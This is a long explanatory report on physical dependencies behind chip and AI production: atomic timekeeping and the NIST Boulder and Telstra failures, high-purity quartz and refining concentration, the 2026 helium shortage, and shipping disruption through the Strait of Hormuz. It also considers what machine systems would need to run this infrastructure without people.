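A clock appears in a table about length because the metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Scientists compare a laser's frequency with an atomic clock, then divide the speed of light by that frequency to get the laser's wavelength, which serves as a very fine ruler.

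Each comparison adds some uncertainty, and references also change with use. An electron beam can leave a thin layer of carbon on whatever it scans, so a reference line may become slightly wider each time a technician measures it.

For daily production, a fab mostly needs its gauges to agree with one another. If they all read half a nanometre too high, the fab can still make good chips, as long as it chose its targets with the same gauges. True accuracy matters more when a mask or replacement tool comes from another company, or when a fab replaces its old gauges and has to reproduce results from years earlier.

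### Who needs the exact time

Navigation satellites, such as those of the Global Positioning System (GPS), carry atomic clocks. An ordinary timing receiver can use their signals to keep time to well within a microsecond. National laboratories also distribute time by optical fibre, radio and the internet.

Mobile networks are among the most demanding users of precise time. Netnod, which distributes Sweden's national time, explains in *Telstra outage* that phones and masts in most modern 5G networks take turns transmitting on the same frequencies. Neighbouring masts have to switch between transmitting and receiving together, or one will transmit while the next is receiving. Their clocks usually have to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common reference.

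Grid operators use accurate time to compare the voltage wave at distant substations. At 60 Hz, a clock error of 1 microsecond shifts the wave's apparent angle by a harmless 0.02 degrees, but an error of 1 millisecond shifts it by about 22 degrees, which could look like a serious disturbance. If satellite time were lost, operators would lose some of their measurements, and some of the equipment that protects lines and locates faults might stop working properly. Generators would keep running because the grid itself keeps them in step.

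When a receiver loses its time signal, a local clock takes over. Engineers call this holdover. If the clock gains or loses time at a steady rate, its error is that rate multiplied by the time elapsed. This calculation leaves out aging and changes in temperature.

| Local clock | Frequency error | Error after one day | Time until 1.5 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good quartz | 1 in 10 billion | 8.6 microseconds | 4 hours |
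| Rubidium | 1 in 100 billion | 0.86 microseconds | 42 hours |
| Caesium | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.009 microseconds | 174 days |

A site with a caesium clock could therefore keep accurate enough time for months without satellites, while a mast with only a quartz clock might drift too far the same day. Atomic clocks are also getting easier to install in more places. Inside GNSS's *Microchip Debuts Radiation-Tolerant Chip-Scale Atomic Clock for Small Satellites* (2026) describes one that draws less than 120 milliwatts. NIST's *New Chip-Based ‘Tape Measure’ for Light Could Revolutionize Mobile Timekeeping* (2026) presents a device that could help provide navigation signals when GPS is unavailable or jammed.

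### The failure in Boulder

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps official American time at its campus in Boulder, Colorado, by taking a weighted average of 16 atomic clocks. According to NIST data up to 2020, the result seldom differed by more than 5 nanoseconds from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's time standard.

On 17 December 2025 high winds damaged power lines around Boulder, and utilities shut off others to prevent wildfires. The NIST campus there lost power and closed to all but emergency staff. Backup generators started as planned, but managers, expecting to lose cooling, shut down some network equipment in advance, which left the timekeeping group without much of its usual monitoring. When a crucial generator failed two days later, NIST physicist Jeff Sherman and his colleagues had to infer the failure from indirect evidence. In the first public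 notice, *Primary time scale failure at NIST Boulder campus* (Sherman, 2025), he said he would try to switch off Boulder's internet time servers so that they would not give out the wrong time.

Facilities staff on site then started a reserve diesel generator, connected it to the laboratory and secured temperature control for the most sensitive clocks. The laboratory had been without mains or generator power for about two hours (Sherman, 2025, *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale*). Batteries had kept all the clocks running, but official time had fallen 4.8 microseconds behind. The fault was in the connection between some of the clocks and the equipment that measures and distributes their time, Sherman told NPR (Michigan Public, 2025, *How a power outage in Colorado caused U.S. official time to be*).

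Once Sherman could see that the error was small and stable, he left the servers on. Time sent over the internet is typically uncertain by about a millisecond anyway, 200 times the error. Customers who compare their clocks with NIST's through GPS switched automatically to clocks in Fort Collins, Colorado, though the outage affected some direct fibre links. Sherman (2025) reported in *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* that by the afternoon of 21 December staff had used a backup time scale in Boulder to reduce the error to a few nanoseconds.

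A less famous failure earlier that month produced an error about 2,000 times as large as Boulder's. On 6 December, the single caesium clock behind all of NIST's internet time servers in Gaithersburg, Maryland, jumped by about 10 milliseconds. One server detected the jump and stopped giving out the time, but most of the others continued because the error was too small to trigger their automatic response, according to *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (Sherman, 2025). Staff planned to install a backup clock three days later.

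Keeping time reliably takes a lot of human attention. At least one trained person at NIST is always on call, and alarm computers in different buildings telephone the staff when something goes wrong. The main time scale in Boulder is backed up by a duplicate and two contingency systems, with smaller time scales at other sites as a last resort. The first contingency system slowly drifts unless an operator programs it by hand, and staff must rearrange cables to put it into service. For security, staff must be physically at the keyboard to give critical commands. An unattended laboratory would have to accept remote control or find some other protection.

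### When all the clocks agree on the wrong answer

If two clocks disagree, at least one is wrong, but a system can't tell which from the disagreement alone. With three, it can use the majority's time if the clocks are independent. A lack of independence between clocks contributed to a failure at Telstra, Australia's largest mobile operator, in July 2026.

Telstra's original 2010 design took time from three sources at Australia's National Measurement Institute and passed it down through layers of servers. Later changes let the servers take time from one another. In October 2025, technicians dealing with an unreliable connection switched the Melbourne server to a GPS receiver that lacked an important firmware update. The week number in the old GPS signal returns to zero after 1,023, so a receiver needs up-to-date software to determine which cycle it is in.

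On 8 July 2026, staff replaced the Melbourne server's chassis to fix its power supply. The receiver restarted with a date 1,024 weeks too early, in November 2006, according to Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026). Servers that took the date from Melbourne passed it on to others, and soon most of the available sources gave the year as 2006. Phones and equipment then began to lose service. The outage affected 8.8 million customers, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million-user outage*, and some emergency calls failed.

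The wrong date began to spread at 2:50 a.m., but technicians did not identify the faulty device until 7:11 a.m. Only a few people checked the timing system's alarms, and only during business hours. The two main timing engineers, who had worked on the replacement that night, were by then on compulsory rest. Technology Audit Partners concluded that Telstra had too few timing engineers and recommended using at least two independent reference sources.

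An unattended fab could make the same mistake with its gauges. Suppose that N gauges share an error c, and that each also has an independent error of typical size s. The typical error of their average is

√(c² + s²/N)

Adding gauges reduces only the second term. With 100 gauges and both c and s at 1.0 nanometre, the gauges' average appears accurate to 0.1 nanometres, judging by the scatter between their readings, but the real error is about 1.0 nanometre. Comparing the gauges with one another can't reveal the shared error, c, because it cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another. Such an error could come from a software fault, a worn reference wafer or a part that ages in the same way in every gauge.

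### Standards from physical constants

One way to keep instruments accurate is to check them against nature. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a particular transition in caesium atoms, which are the same everywhere. The planes of atoms in a silicon crystal, 0.192 nanometres apart, can serve as a ruler. A superconducting device called a Josephson junction produces voltages fixed by a frequency and two constants of nature. Two laboratories could use these effects to arrive at the same units without ever exchanging an instrument.

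However, real equipment never measures the constants under perfect conditions. Clocks run faster at higher altitude, where gravity is weaker, so a clock in Boulder gains about 15 nanoseconds a day on one at sea level. Scientists have to correct for this, and for magnetic fields and heat. If a machine system used the wrong correction in every clock, they would again all show the same wrong time. Clocks based on different atoms and designs are more likely to expose such a mistake, as long as they don't share software.

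The equipment needs maintenance as well. Lasers and vacuum pumps wear out, caesium clocks eventually need new tubes, and many Josephson standards work only at about −269 °C. But the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Fifteen years young* (2026) reports that the observatory's rubidium fountains, clocks that use lasers to cool atoms and toss them upwards, have run continuously for 15 years. Three of the observatory's scientists described timekeeping at the level of 100 nanoseconds after 12 years of holdover, meaning without correction from an outside reference. The observatory's staff developed, built and operated these clocks. A system without people would have to repair them and eventually build new ones, using lasers and electronics from factories that also depend on accurate measurement.

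## Mining, refining and purifying the materials

Fabs need very pure materials to make good chips. Miners dig up the ores in many countries, but refiners purify them in fewer places, often in China. Losing one of these places does not always stop chip production. In 2026 war cut off about a third of the world's supply of helium, a gas that fabs use in hundreds of steps. By November there were no reports of a fab closing for lack of it. Stocks, recycling and American helium helped, as did chipmakers' ability to outbid other users.

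### From quartz to a silicon crystal

The silicon in wafers comes from quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Manufacturers also use quartz to make crucibles, the bowls in which they melt silicon. Quartz for silicon is plentiful, but most of the quartz pure enough for the best crucibles comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

1. Miners at Spruce Pine dig out a coarse, pale rock. About a quarter of it is quartz, and most of the rest is feldspar and mica.
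2. Plant operators crush the rock, separate out the other minerals and wash the quartz in acid. Hot chlorine gas removes more of the metals. The resulting sand is about 99.998 percent silicon dioxide, and the best grades exceed 99.999 percent.
3. A crucible maker spreads the sand inside a spinning mould and fuses it with an electric arc.
4. Elsewhere, furnace crews heat ordinary quartz with coal or charcoal to about 2,000 °C. The carbon removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 99 percent pure.
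5. A chemical plant turns this silicon into a liquid, distils it repeatedly and converts it back into a solid. In the best grades, metals and other electrically active impurities make up only about one atom in 100 billion.
6. A crystal grower melts the purified silicon in the crucible, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls it up. The silicon solidifies on the seed as a single crystal, which saws cut into wafers.

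Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, and the molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible's wall. This leaves 10 to 20 oxygen atoms per million in a typical crystal, which engineers can tolerate and which even strengthens the wafer. Other impurities do more harm. How much of an impurity enters the crystal depends on

C_crystal = k × C_melt

where C is the impurity's concentration and k is a constant for each element. For iron, k is about 0.00001, so nearly all of it stays in the melt. For boron, k is about 0.8, so crystal growing removes very little and the chemical plant has to remove the boron beforehand. Sodium causes trouble in another way, by making the crucible's glassy wall crystallise and shed particles, which can ruin the crystal. A crucible usually cracks as it cools, so wafer makers constantly need new ones.

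### Hurricane Helene at Spruce Pine

Estimates of Spruce Pine's share of the world's high-purity quartz range from 70 to 90 percent. Sibelco of Belgium and The Quartz Corp of Norway run the mines. Both stopped work on 26 September 2024 because of Hurricane Helene, which brought about 600 millimetres of rain in a few days and cut the town's power, roads and railway.

Sibelco found only minor damage and restarted after about two weeks. The Quartz Corp also resumed work within weeks. It had kept stocks at several locations since a fire in 2008, and its customers had stocks of their own, so chip production continued as normal.

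Suppose crucible makers had three months of quartz in stock and lost 80 percent of their supply. A two-week stoppage would use only 0.4 months of stock, but a long one would exhaust it in 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 months. Helene is therefore weak evidence of how the industry would cope if the mines closed for a year.

In that case, chipmakers could probably outbid the solar industry, which uses more of this quartz than they do. Manufacturers can also make very pure quartz glass from silicon compounds, but it costs more. In 2025 China announced that it had found high-purity quartz in Henan and Xinjiang, though wafer makers would need to test crucibles made from it before relying on them.

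### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

The table compares the largest national shares of mining and refining. The copper, bauxite and zinc figures come from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and the rare-earth figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), all for 2024. The gallium and germanium shares are estimates by the consultancy Project Blue, quoted in *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*.

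| Material | Largest share of mining | Largest share of refining |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile, 23% | China, 44% |
| Rare earths for magnets | China, 60% | China, 91% |
| Gallium | By-product of bauxite (Guinea, 29%) | China, 99% |
| Germanium | Mostly a by-product of zinc (China, 33%) | China, nearly 60% |

China's share of copper refining alone adds about 1,900 points to that market's concentration index, just above the American threshold, while Chile's share of copper mining adds about 530 points to the index for mining.

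Rare earths show why refining is hard to establish in new places. They occur together and react almost identically, so refiners separate them by repeatedly mixing a solution of the metals with an oily liquid that absorbs one metal slightly better than another. If each stage multiplies the ratio between two metals by β, then n ideal stages multiply it by βⁿ. If β is 1.5, going from a ratio of 1:1 to 10,000:1 takes ln(10,000)/ln(1.5), or about 23 stages. Real plants can need hundreds because they separate many metals and recirculate much of the liquid. Operators have to keep all the stages in balance, and the effects of a mistake may take weeks to clear.

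Copper smelters normally charge miners a fee for processing their ore, but there is now so much smelting capacity, especially in China, that the Chilean miner Antofagasta and a Chinese smelter agreed on a fee of zero for 2026. Few investors outside China would build a new smelter on those terms without government help.

Data centres still use only a small share of most of these metals. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) cites IEA estimates that in 2030 they will need over half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year, or up to 2 percent of world demand for each. Their share of gallium demand could exceed a tenth. A copper shortage would therefore affect data centres mainly by raising the price, and they can afford to pay more than most buyers. Gallium is a greater worry because one government can stop nearly all of the supply.

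### China's export controls

In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium. Its customs data show exports of about 5 tonnes of gallium products and 8 tonnes of germanium products in July, then none in August while exporters waited for licences. China approved most of the early applications, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. In December 2024 it went further and banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials. CSET (2024) translated the notice, which also bans sales of any dual-use goods to American military users. (Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses.)

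Outside China, the price of germanium more than tripled between mid-2023 and September 2025, to about $5,000 a kilogram, and the price of gallium more than doubled. Even so, the USGS estimated that a complete ban on both metals would cost the American economy only $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of annual output, with about half of the loss in the chip sector. In the months after China's export ban began, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped, and much of the metal had probably come from China despite the ban.

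Controls on rare earths had a faster effect. China began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, and in May its exports of rare-earth magnets were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week. Exports recovered within months as China issued more licences.

China suspended some of these measures after Presidents Trump and Xi met in October 2025. The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November 2026, but China has extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A wider set of rare-earth rules from October 2025 is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to Powell's personal blog essay *Ever heard of Fluorspar?* (2026).

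These suspensions only partly restore trade. Mining Technology notes that the three metals are still on China's control list, so exporters still need licences, and that the ban on sales to military users has stayed in force. Manufacturers would normally need much longer than two months to approve a substitute, so buyers who wait to see what happens in January could have no alternative ready.

Silicon or silicon carbide can replace gallium nitride in power converters if engineers redesign the converters. Gallium and indium are harder to replace in the lasers used in optical links because the lasers' wavelength depends on compounds of these metals. Refiners outside China can recover germanium from zinc residues and from scrap lenses and fibre, but they need time to build the equipment.

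Exports can shrink without a ban. Powell argues that China's growing chip industry will use more of the country's nitrogen trifluoride, which cleans chipmaking tools, and tungsten hexafluoride, which fabs use to deposit tungsten. That would leave less for foreign fabs. The argument seems plausible, and China gave a similar reason when it stopped exporting helium in July 2026.

### Where helium comes from and why fabs need it

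Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay. Some of it collects beneath the same impermeable rocks that trap natural gas, and most producers can afford to extract it only because they are already processing the gas. Helium makes up only about 0.04 percent of the gas in Qatar's main field, but Qatar chills that gas to make liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export. Methane becomes liquid at −162 °C and helium only at −269 °C, so the helium remains a gas, which the plant can collect and purify.

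Helium output therefore depends much more on demand for natural gas than on the price of helium. Algeria has the equipment to produce 50 million cubic metres of helium a year, but made 11 million in 2025 because its LNG plants ran at less than 40 percent of capacity, according to Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l’hélium*. A company in Minnesota has found helium that doesn't come with natural gas, but will need years to bring it to market.

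Fabs use helium mainly to control temperature. In an etching machine, the wafer sits on a cooled plate in a near-vacuum, so little heat crosses the tiny gap between them. Helium fed into the gap conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen, and it doesn't react with anything. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better, but it burns. Fabs also use helium to carry other gases. They use it to find leaks too, because its small atoms escape through holes that air barely enters.

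Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, says that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in his factory use helium and that the factory would have to shut down without it (CBS News, *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*). The physicist Moses Chan suggests neon, another unreactive gas, as a substitute, but says it might cost 10,000 times as much (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

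### How the world lost a third of its helium

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped Qatar's helium in the Persian Gulf, and in March Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the gas complex that produces it. Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, 33 percent of the world's total, according to USGS figures in Kommersant's *Из электроники выпускают газ* (2026). The United States produced 81 million and Russia 18 million.

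Qatar says full repairs will take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) reports an estimate of three to five years and quotes Karen Hui of the Asia Pacific Foundation, who doubts that Qatar will fully restart until it trusts that the strait is safe.

The Russian consultancy Implementa estimated in March that the world would be short of 5.2 million cubic metres of helium a month. That is Qatar's entire monthly output, so the estimate ignores any spare capacity elsewhere. Algérie360 puts prewar world capacity at 207 million cubic metres a year and demand at 176 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, capacity would fall short of demand by about 32 million a year, or 2.7 million a month. This is about half of Implementa's figure and 18 percent of demand, and it assumes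 that every remaining plant could run at full capacity and sell to anyone.

On 14 April Russia's government published Decree No. 404, which requires licences for helium exports until the end of 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *Helium added to the list of goods subject to temporary export licensing*. Helium can leave the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc led by Russia, only if the prime minister or one of his deputies approves (Interfax's *Russian govt brings in temporary authorization procedure for helium exports* (2026)). The government said it wanted to protect domestic supplies, including those for making optical fibre. But analysts at NEFT Research told Kommersant that Russia produces almost four times as much helium as it uses and has little use for the surplus except to export it.

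The decree probably reduced Western chipmakers' helium supply only slightly, since the European Union had already restricted Russian imports in 2024. The larger loss may be the extra helium that Russia could have supplied. Its plants are designed to make about 72 million cubic metres a year, four times their 2025 output and more than Qatar produced, but technical delays and sanctions have limited their production.

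On 10 July, China's commerce ministry and customs administration banned helium exports with immediate effect. They described the ban as temporary but gave no end date (Beijing News, 2026). Chinese trade law allows temporary bans on goods outside the regular control list for reasons that include a domestic shortage, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls. At a press conference on 16 July, the ministry said that China is a major importer of helium and needs to secure its own supply (MOFCOM, 2026). Because China imports most of its helium, the ban may mainly have stopped traders from reselling imported gas abroad.

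### The turn to American helium

Taiwan was the most exposed of the large buyers. It bought nearly 88 percent of its helium and other rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). The share bought from the United States rose from under 4 percent in 2025 to nearly 60 percent in the first half of 2026 (United Daily News, 2026). By July the United States was the largest helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

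Rich Brooke, a former executive at the gas supplier Air Liquide, told CBS News that chipmakers in Asia had traditionally approved only two sources of helium, Qatar and Exxon in the United States. That helps to explain why so many of them turned to America so quickly, since already having a second approved source probably saved them months of testing.

American helium exports have risen 70 percent since the war began, according to Census Bureau data cited by CBS News. If that figure measures volume and the increase lasted a year, annual exports would grow from 38 million cubic metres to about 65 million. The extra 27 million would replace about two fifths of Qatar's output, but would leave American users with only 16 million of the 81 million the country produces, down from 43 million. If the figure is in dollars, the volume may have grown much less, because spot prices have tripled.

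American helium plants are already running at full capacity, according to UA.News (2026), so the extra exports have to come from stocks or from American customers, and both seem to be happening. Suppliers are drawing on helium stored in three underground salt caverns, two in the United States and one in Germany. One of Polar's three suppliers has started rationing helium, and a supplier to a University of Chicago laboratory offered it half of what it had used the year before. The laboratory needs helium to keep its magnets cold and had to consider which machines to sacrifice.

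The new arrangement is more fragile in one respect, because helium production is more concentrated. Before the war, production had a concentration index of about 3,000, much lower than that of gallium or rare-earth processing. If Qatar loses all its output and other countries' output stays the same, the American share rises to 64 percent and the index to about 4,300. Most American helium also comes from a single plant in Wyoming. A long stoppage there could now do more damage than the loss of Ras Laffan did, because there is no other large supplier. Wang (2026) gives a similar warning in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

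The United States sold the last of its government helium reserve in 2024. On 23 October 2026 the Department of Energy put helium on its list of critical materials, which makes producers eligible for more federal funding. The USGS had listed helium as critical in 2018 but later removed it because domestic supply seemed secure, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ đưa khí heli vào danh sách vật liệu thiết yếu*.

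### Early alarms and what chipmakers reported

Many people expected serious trouble in the spring. In April Kommersant cited a report by the price-reporting agency Argus that helium stocks at some memory-chip makers had fallen to an "alarming level". Russia's prime minister warned that production of chips and AI systems was under threat (The Moscow Times' *Russia Introduces Helium Export Controls Amid Global Shortage*, 2026).

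Others expected little harm. Hutcheson's *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect* (2026) looked at nine earlier disasters in the chip industry's supply chain, one of which removed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. A year after each disaster, chip sales were on average within 1 percent of trend. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) argued that chipmakers had helium stocks and recycling equipment, and could easily outbid other industries for more.

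So far, the optimists have been right about chip production. Ten weeks into the disruption, Hutcheson's *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on sales or output. TSMC expected no near-term impact, and the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin each quarter. The memory maker SK Hynix said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. At the end of July, Wang reported no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace she had not heard of any company closing a plant.

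Chipmakers have reasons to reassure their investors, so their statements alone would be weak evidence, but their suppliers' results support them. The gas companies Linde and Air Liquide both reported double-digit third-quarter growth in sales to electronics makers (Rhodes, 2026, *AI chip demand powers third-quarter growth at chemical, industrial gas makers*). Higher helium prices may account for some of that, but such growth would be hard to explain if fabs were closing.

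Hutcheson's average over nine disasters is less reassuring about the next few years, because it may not apply to a disruption that lasts three to five years. The nine were short, and companies can get through short disruptions with stocks and overtime. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* predicts that a long shortage would push scarce production capacity towards the most profitable chips. Makers of cheaper chips for cars and appliances would then be affected first, and AI accelerators would be among the last products affected.

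The helium market was still tight at the end of November. Chinese buyers were paying 90 to 95 yuan per cubic metre for imported helium, the same as in mid-November, while the price of domestic helium had risen by 10 yuan to between 70 and 76 yuan (*氦气*, Zhuochuang, 2026).

### Stocks, recycling and who gets supplied first

The formula for how long a stock lasts, T = S / (l − c), shows why the same shortage could look mild in one country and frightening in another. If every buyer starts with five months of helium (an illustrative figure), a buyer that loses a third of its supply and replaces none of it can last 15 months.

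| Buyer | Share of supply lost | Time until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| World average | 33% | 15 months |
| South Korea | 64% (reported share from Qatar) | 7.8 months |
| Taiwan | 88% | 5.7 months |

Without replacement helium, a South Korean stock would have run out around the end of October 2026 and a Taiwanese one about two months earlier. Since the fabs kept running, they must have found other supplies, used less, or started with larger stocks. If extra American helium covered 56% of Taiwan's normal use, as the change in its import shares suggests, the Taiwanese stock would last 5 / (0.88 − 0.56) = 15.6 months. This estimate is rough because total imports may have fallen and the figures include January and February, before the war.

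Helium is difficult to stockpile. A container can hold it as a liquid for only 35 to 40 days before too much boils off. Salt caverns can store it as a gas for much longer, but gas companies own the caverns, and a fab in Taiwan can use that helium only if a supplier liquefies it and ships it in time.

Recycling is often more useful. A recovery system collects used helium from the tools, removes the air and process gases, and returns the helium to the fab. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of its helium, according to Hutcheson. A fab that uses 100 units a month and recovers 85 buys only 15, so a tank with 75 units lasts five months instead of less than one.

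However, recycling can fill a new supply gap only if the fab was not already recycling. If a South Korean fab began to recover 30 percent of its helium during the shortage, its illustrative stock would last 14.7 months (5 / (0.64 − 0.3)) instead of 7.8. A fab that was already recovering 85 percent would have much less left to save.

Priority for high-paying buyers has probably mattered at least as much. Estimates of the chip industry's share of helium use range from 10 to 20 percent. If chips take 15 percent and the world is 18 percent short, fabs can have all they need as long as everyone else cuts back by about 21 percent. Fabs can afford to outbid other buyers because helium is a very small part of a chip's cost. But outbidding works only when the other bidders are poorer and governments let the gas leave the country.

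### What mines and refineries do without people

Large open-pit mines are among the most automated workplaces in the supply chain. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks, drills and ore trains at its iron mines in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The company estimated that in 2017 each driverless truck ran for about 700 more hours than a truck with a driver, and that hauling costs were about 15 percent lower. These mines suit automation because the trucks repeat the same journeys on private roads and the company can afford to map everything. By contrast, many people still dig cobalt, tin and tantalum ores by hand.

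Even in the most automated pits, people load explosives into many of the drill holes, clear rocks that jam the crusher, and repair conveyors, pumps and trucks. A tyre on a large mining truck can weigh several tonnes, and mechanics change it with a special machine. Geologists take samples because the ore varies across the deposit. The site changes as crews remove ore, so people have to extend the roads, drains and power lines.

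Refineries run largely by themselves on an ordinary day. Instruments measure temperature, pressure and flow, and software adjusts the valves while a few operators watch from a control room. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that an AI system had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention, doing work that operators had previously done by hand.

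But 35 days is short compared with the several years such plants typically run between major overhauls. During an overhaul, hundreds or thousands of contractors may open the vessels, scrape out deposits, renew linings, replace valves and weld pipes. The acid and chlorine used to purify quartz and silicon also corrode the equipment. At silicon furnaces, crews still work close to the molten metal to open the tapping hole and clear blockages, although some plants use remote-controlled machines.

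A machine system that took over this work would need robots that can tolerate heat, dust and acid, and that can weld inside a vessel whose exact condition nobody knows until it is open. It would also need reliable instruments to test the purity of each batch. Rebuilding a damaged plant such as Ras Laffan would be even harder, because crews there have to inspect the equipment piece by piece, order large custom-made parts, and fit them to the equipment that survived.

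## Moving goods and data

Refined materials, chips and transformers usually have to travel to where they are used, often between continents. Ordinary trucks and container ships are plentiful, so a shipper who loses one can normally hire another. But some cargoes need vehicles of which only dozens or hundreds exist, and ships can reach some ports by only one route. In 2026 war nearly closed one such route, the Strait of Hormuz, and nine months later traffic was still far below normal. Data crosses the oceans in cables, which only about 22 ships are equipped to repair.

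### Which vehicle for which cargo

The choice between air and sea freight depends mainly on the cargo's value per kilogram. Suppose air freight costs $5 a kilogram. Flying a tonne of iron ore worth $100 would cost $5,000, or fifty times its value, while flying a 2-kilogram accelerator worth $30,000 would cost $10. Sending the accelerator by sea might take 30 days longer, and at 10 percent annual interest the delay alone would cost the buyer about $250.

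| Cargo | Usual transport | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Ore, coal and oil | Bulk carriers and tankers | Deep-water berths and safe straits |
| Liquefied natural gas | Ships with tanks at −162 °C | The ships, and crews trained for them |
| Liquid helium | Insulated containers at −269 °C | The containers |
| Chips and chipmaking tools | Aircraft | Large freighters |
| Large transformers | Special rail cars and trailers | The cars, and roads and bridges that can bear the weight |

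A standard EUV machine ships in about 40 containers, which fill three Boeing 747 freighters. The 747 freighter's nose swings open, so ground crews can load long crates that would not fit through a side door. Boeing delivered the last one in January 2023, so airlines will eventually have to replace the fleet with a different aircraft.

The heaviest transformers have to go by land or water. On a railway, they often travel in a Schnabel car. The transformer hangs between the car's two halves and forms its middle, and dozens of axles spread the weight. North America has only a few dozen of these cars. Planners have to check every bridge, tunnel and tight curve along the route. If the substation has no railway, a crew moves the transformer onto a trailer and drives the last stretch at about walking pace, while utility workers lift overhead wires out of the way.

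### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is 21 miles wide and is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In the week before the war, it carried 38 percent of the world's seaborne crude oil and 19 percent of its liquefied natural gas, but only 3 percent of container trade, according to *Strait of Hormuz Disruptions* (2026), a briefing by the UN trade agency UNCTAD. Chips and their parts mostly travel by other routes, so the closure affected AI mainly through fuel, helium and air freight.

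An average of 129 ships a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz between 1 and 27 February. After the war began on 28 February, traffic fell within days to fewer than ten ships a day. The largest container lines suspended their crossings and sent ships around southern Africa, according to Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*. Euronews (2026) contrasts the closure with earlier trouble in the Red Sea, which ships could sail around. No other sea route reaches the ports inside the Gulf, so cargo bound for them had to continue overland from ports outside or wait. More than 3,000 containers sat in Karachi for weeks, Czapp reports, and in late April Pakistan opened six overland routes for goods bound for Iran.

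A ceasefire in June briefly brought ships back. *Ships took advantage of an opening in the Strait of Hormuz* (Yurkevich, 2026) reports 70 crossings on 24 June, the most since the war began. Some 11,000 seafarers and 500 ships were still stranded then. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, had begun to evacuate them but stopped the next day, after an attack on a ship in the Gulf of Oman. By 10 September visible crossings had fallen to seven a day, according to *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (Reuters, 2026).

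It is hard to say how far traffic has recovered since then, because many ships switch off the transponders that trackers rely on. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* counts only visible ships. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) gives the number of crossings the US Navy assisted. Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026) reports oil exports and cites a British naval office that combines counts of visible ships with American figures it can't verify.

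| Measure | Period in 2026 | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| Visible commercial ships | Last week of November | 6% |
| Crossings with US assistance | 22–25 November | 23% |
| Visible ships plus US-reported crossings | Week reported on 13 November | about 35% |
| Gulf oil exports, excluding Oman | October | 74% |

The true figure for ships is probably closer to a third than to 6 percent. Oil exports have recovered further, partly because pipelines carry some of the oil to ports outside the strait. Exports of refined products were still about half their prewar level. Tanker traffic rose in November despite more attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026). But attackers hit 17 tankers in the strait that month, and 218 commercial ships were stationary to the east of it, so the recovery could easily reverse.

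### Stranded containers and grounded aircraft

About 200 helium containers were stuck in the Middle East when the Iran war began, according to Fortune (2026). Each container costs about $1 million, and any helium left inside boils off within weeks. Asian buyers did not notice the loss at once, because containers that had already left the Gulf took several weeks to reach them (AP, *Iran war halts Qatar helium output, threatening global tech supply chains*, 2026).

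The number of loads that a fleet can deliver each day is

loads per day = containers / days per round trip

A fleet of 600 helium containers that each made a round trip in 75 days would deliver 8 loads a day. If 200 were stranded and new routes lengthened the trip to 90 days, the rest would deliver only 400 / 90 = 4.4 loads a day, 44 percent less. In 2026 the lost production in Qatar probably mattered more than the lost containers. But American helium could replace that production only as fast as suppliers could find containers. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* warned in March that repositioning and refilling the stranded ones might take months.

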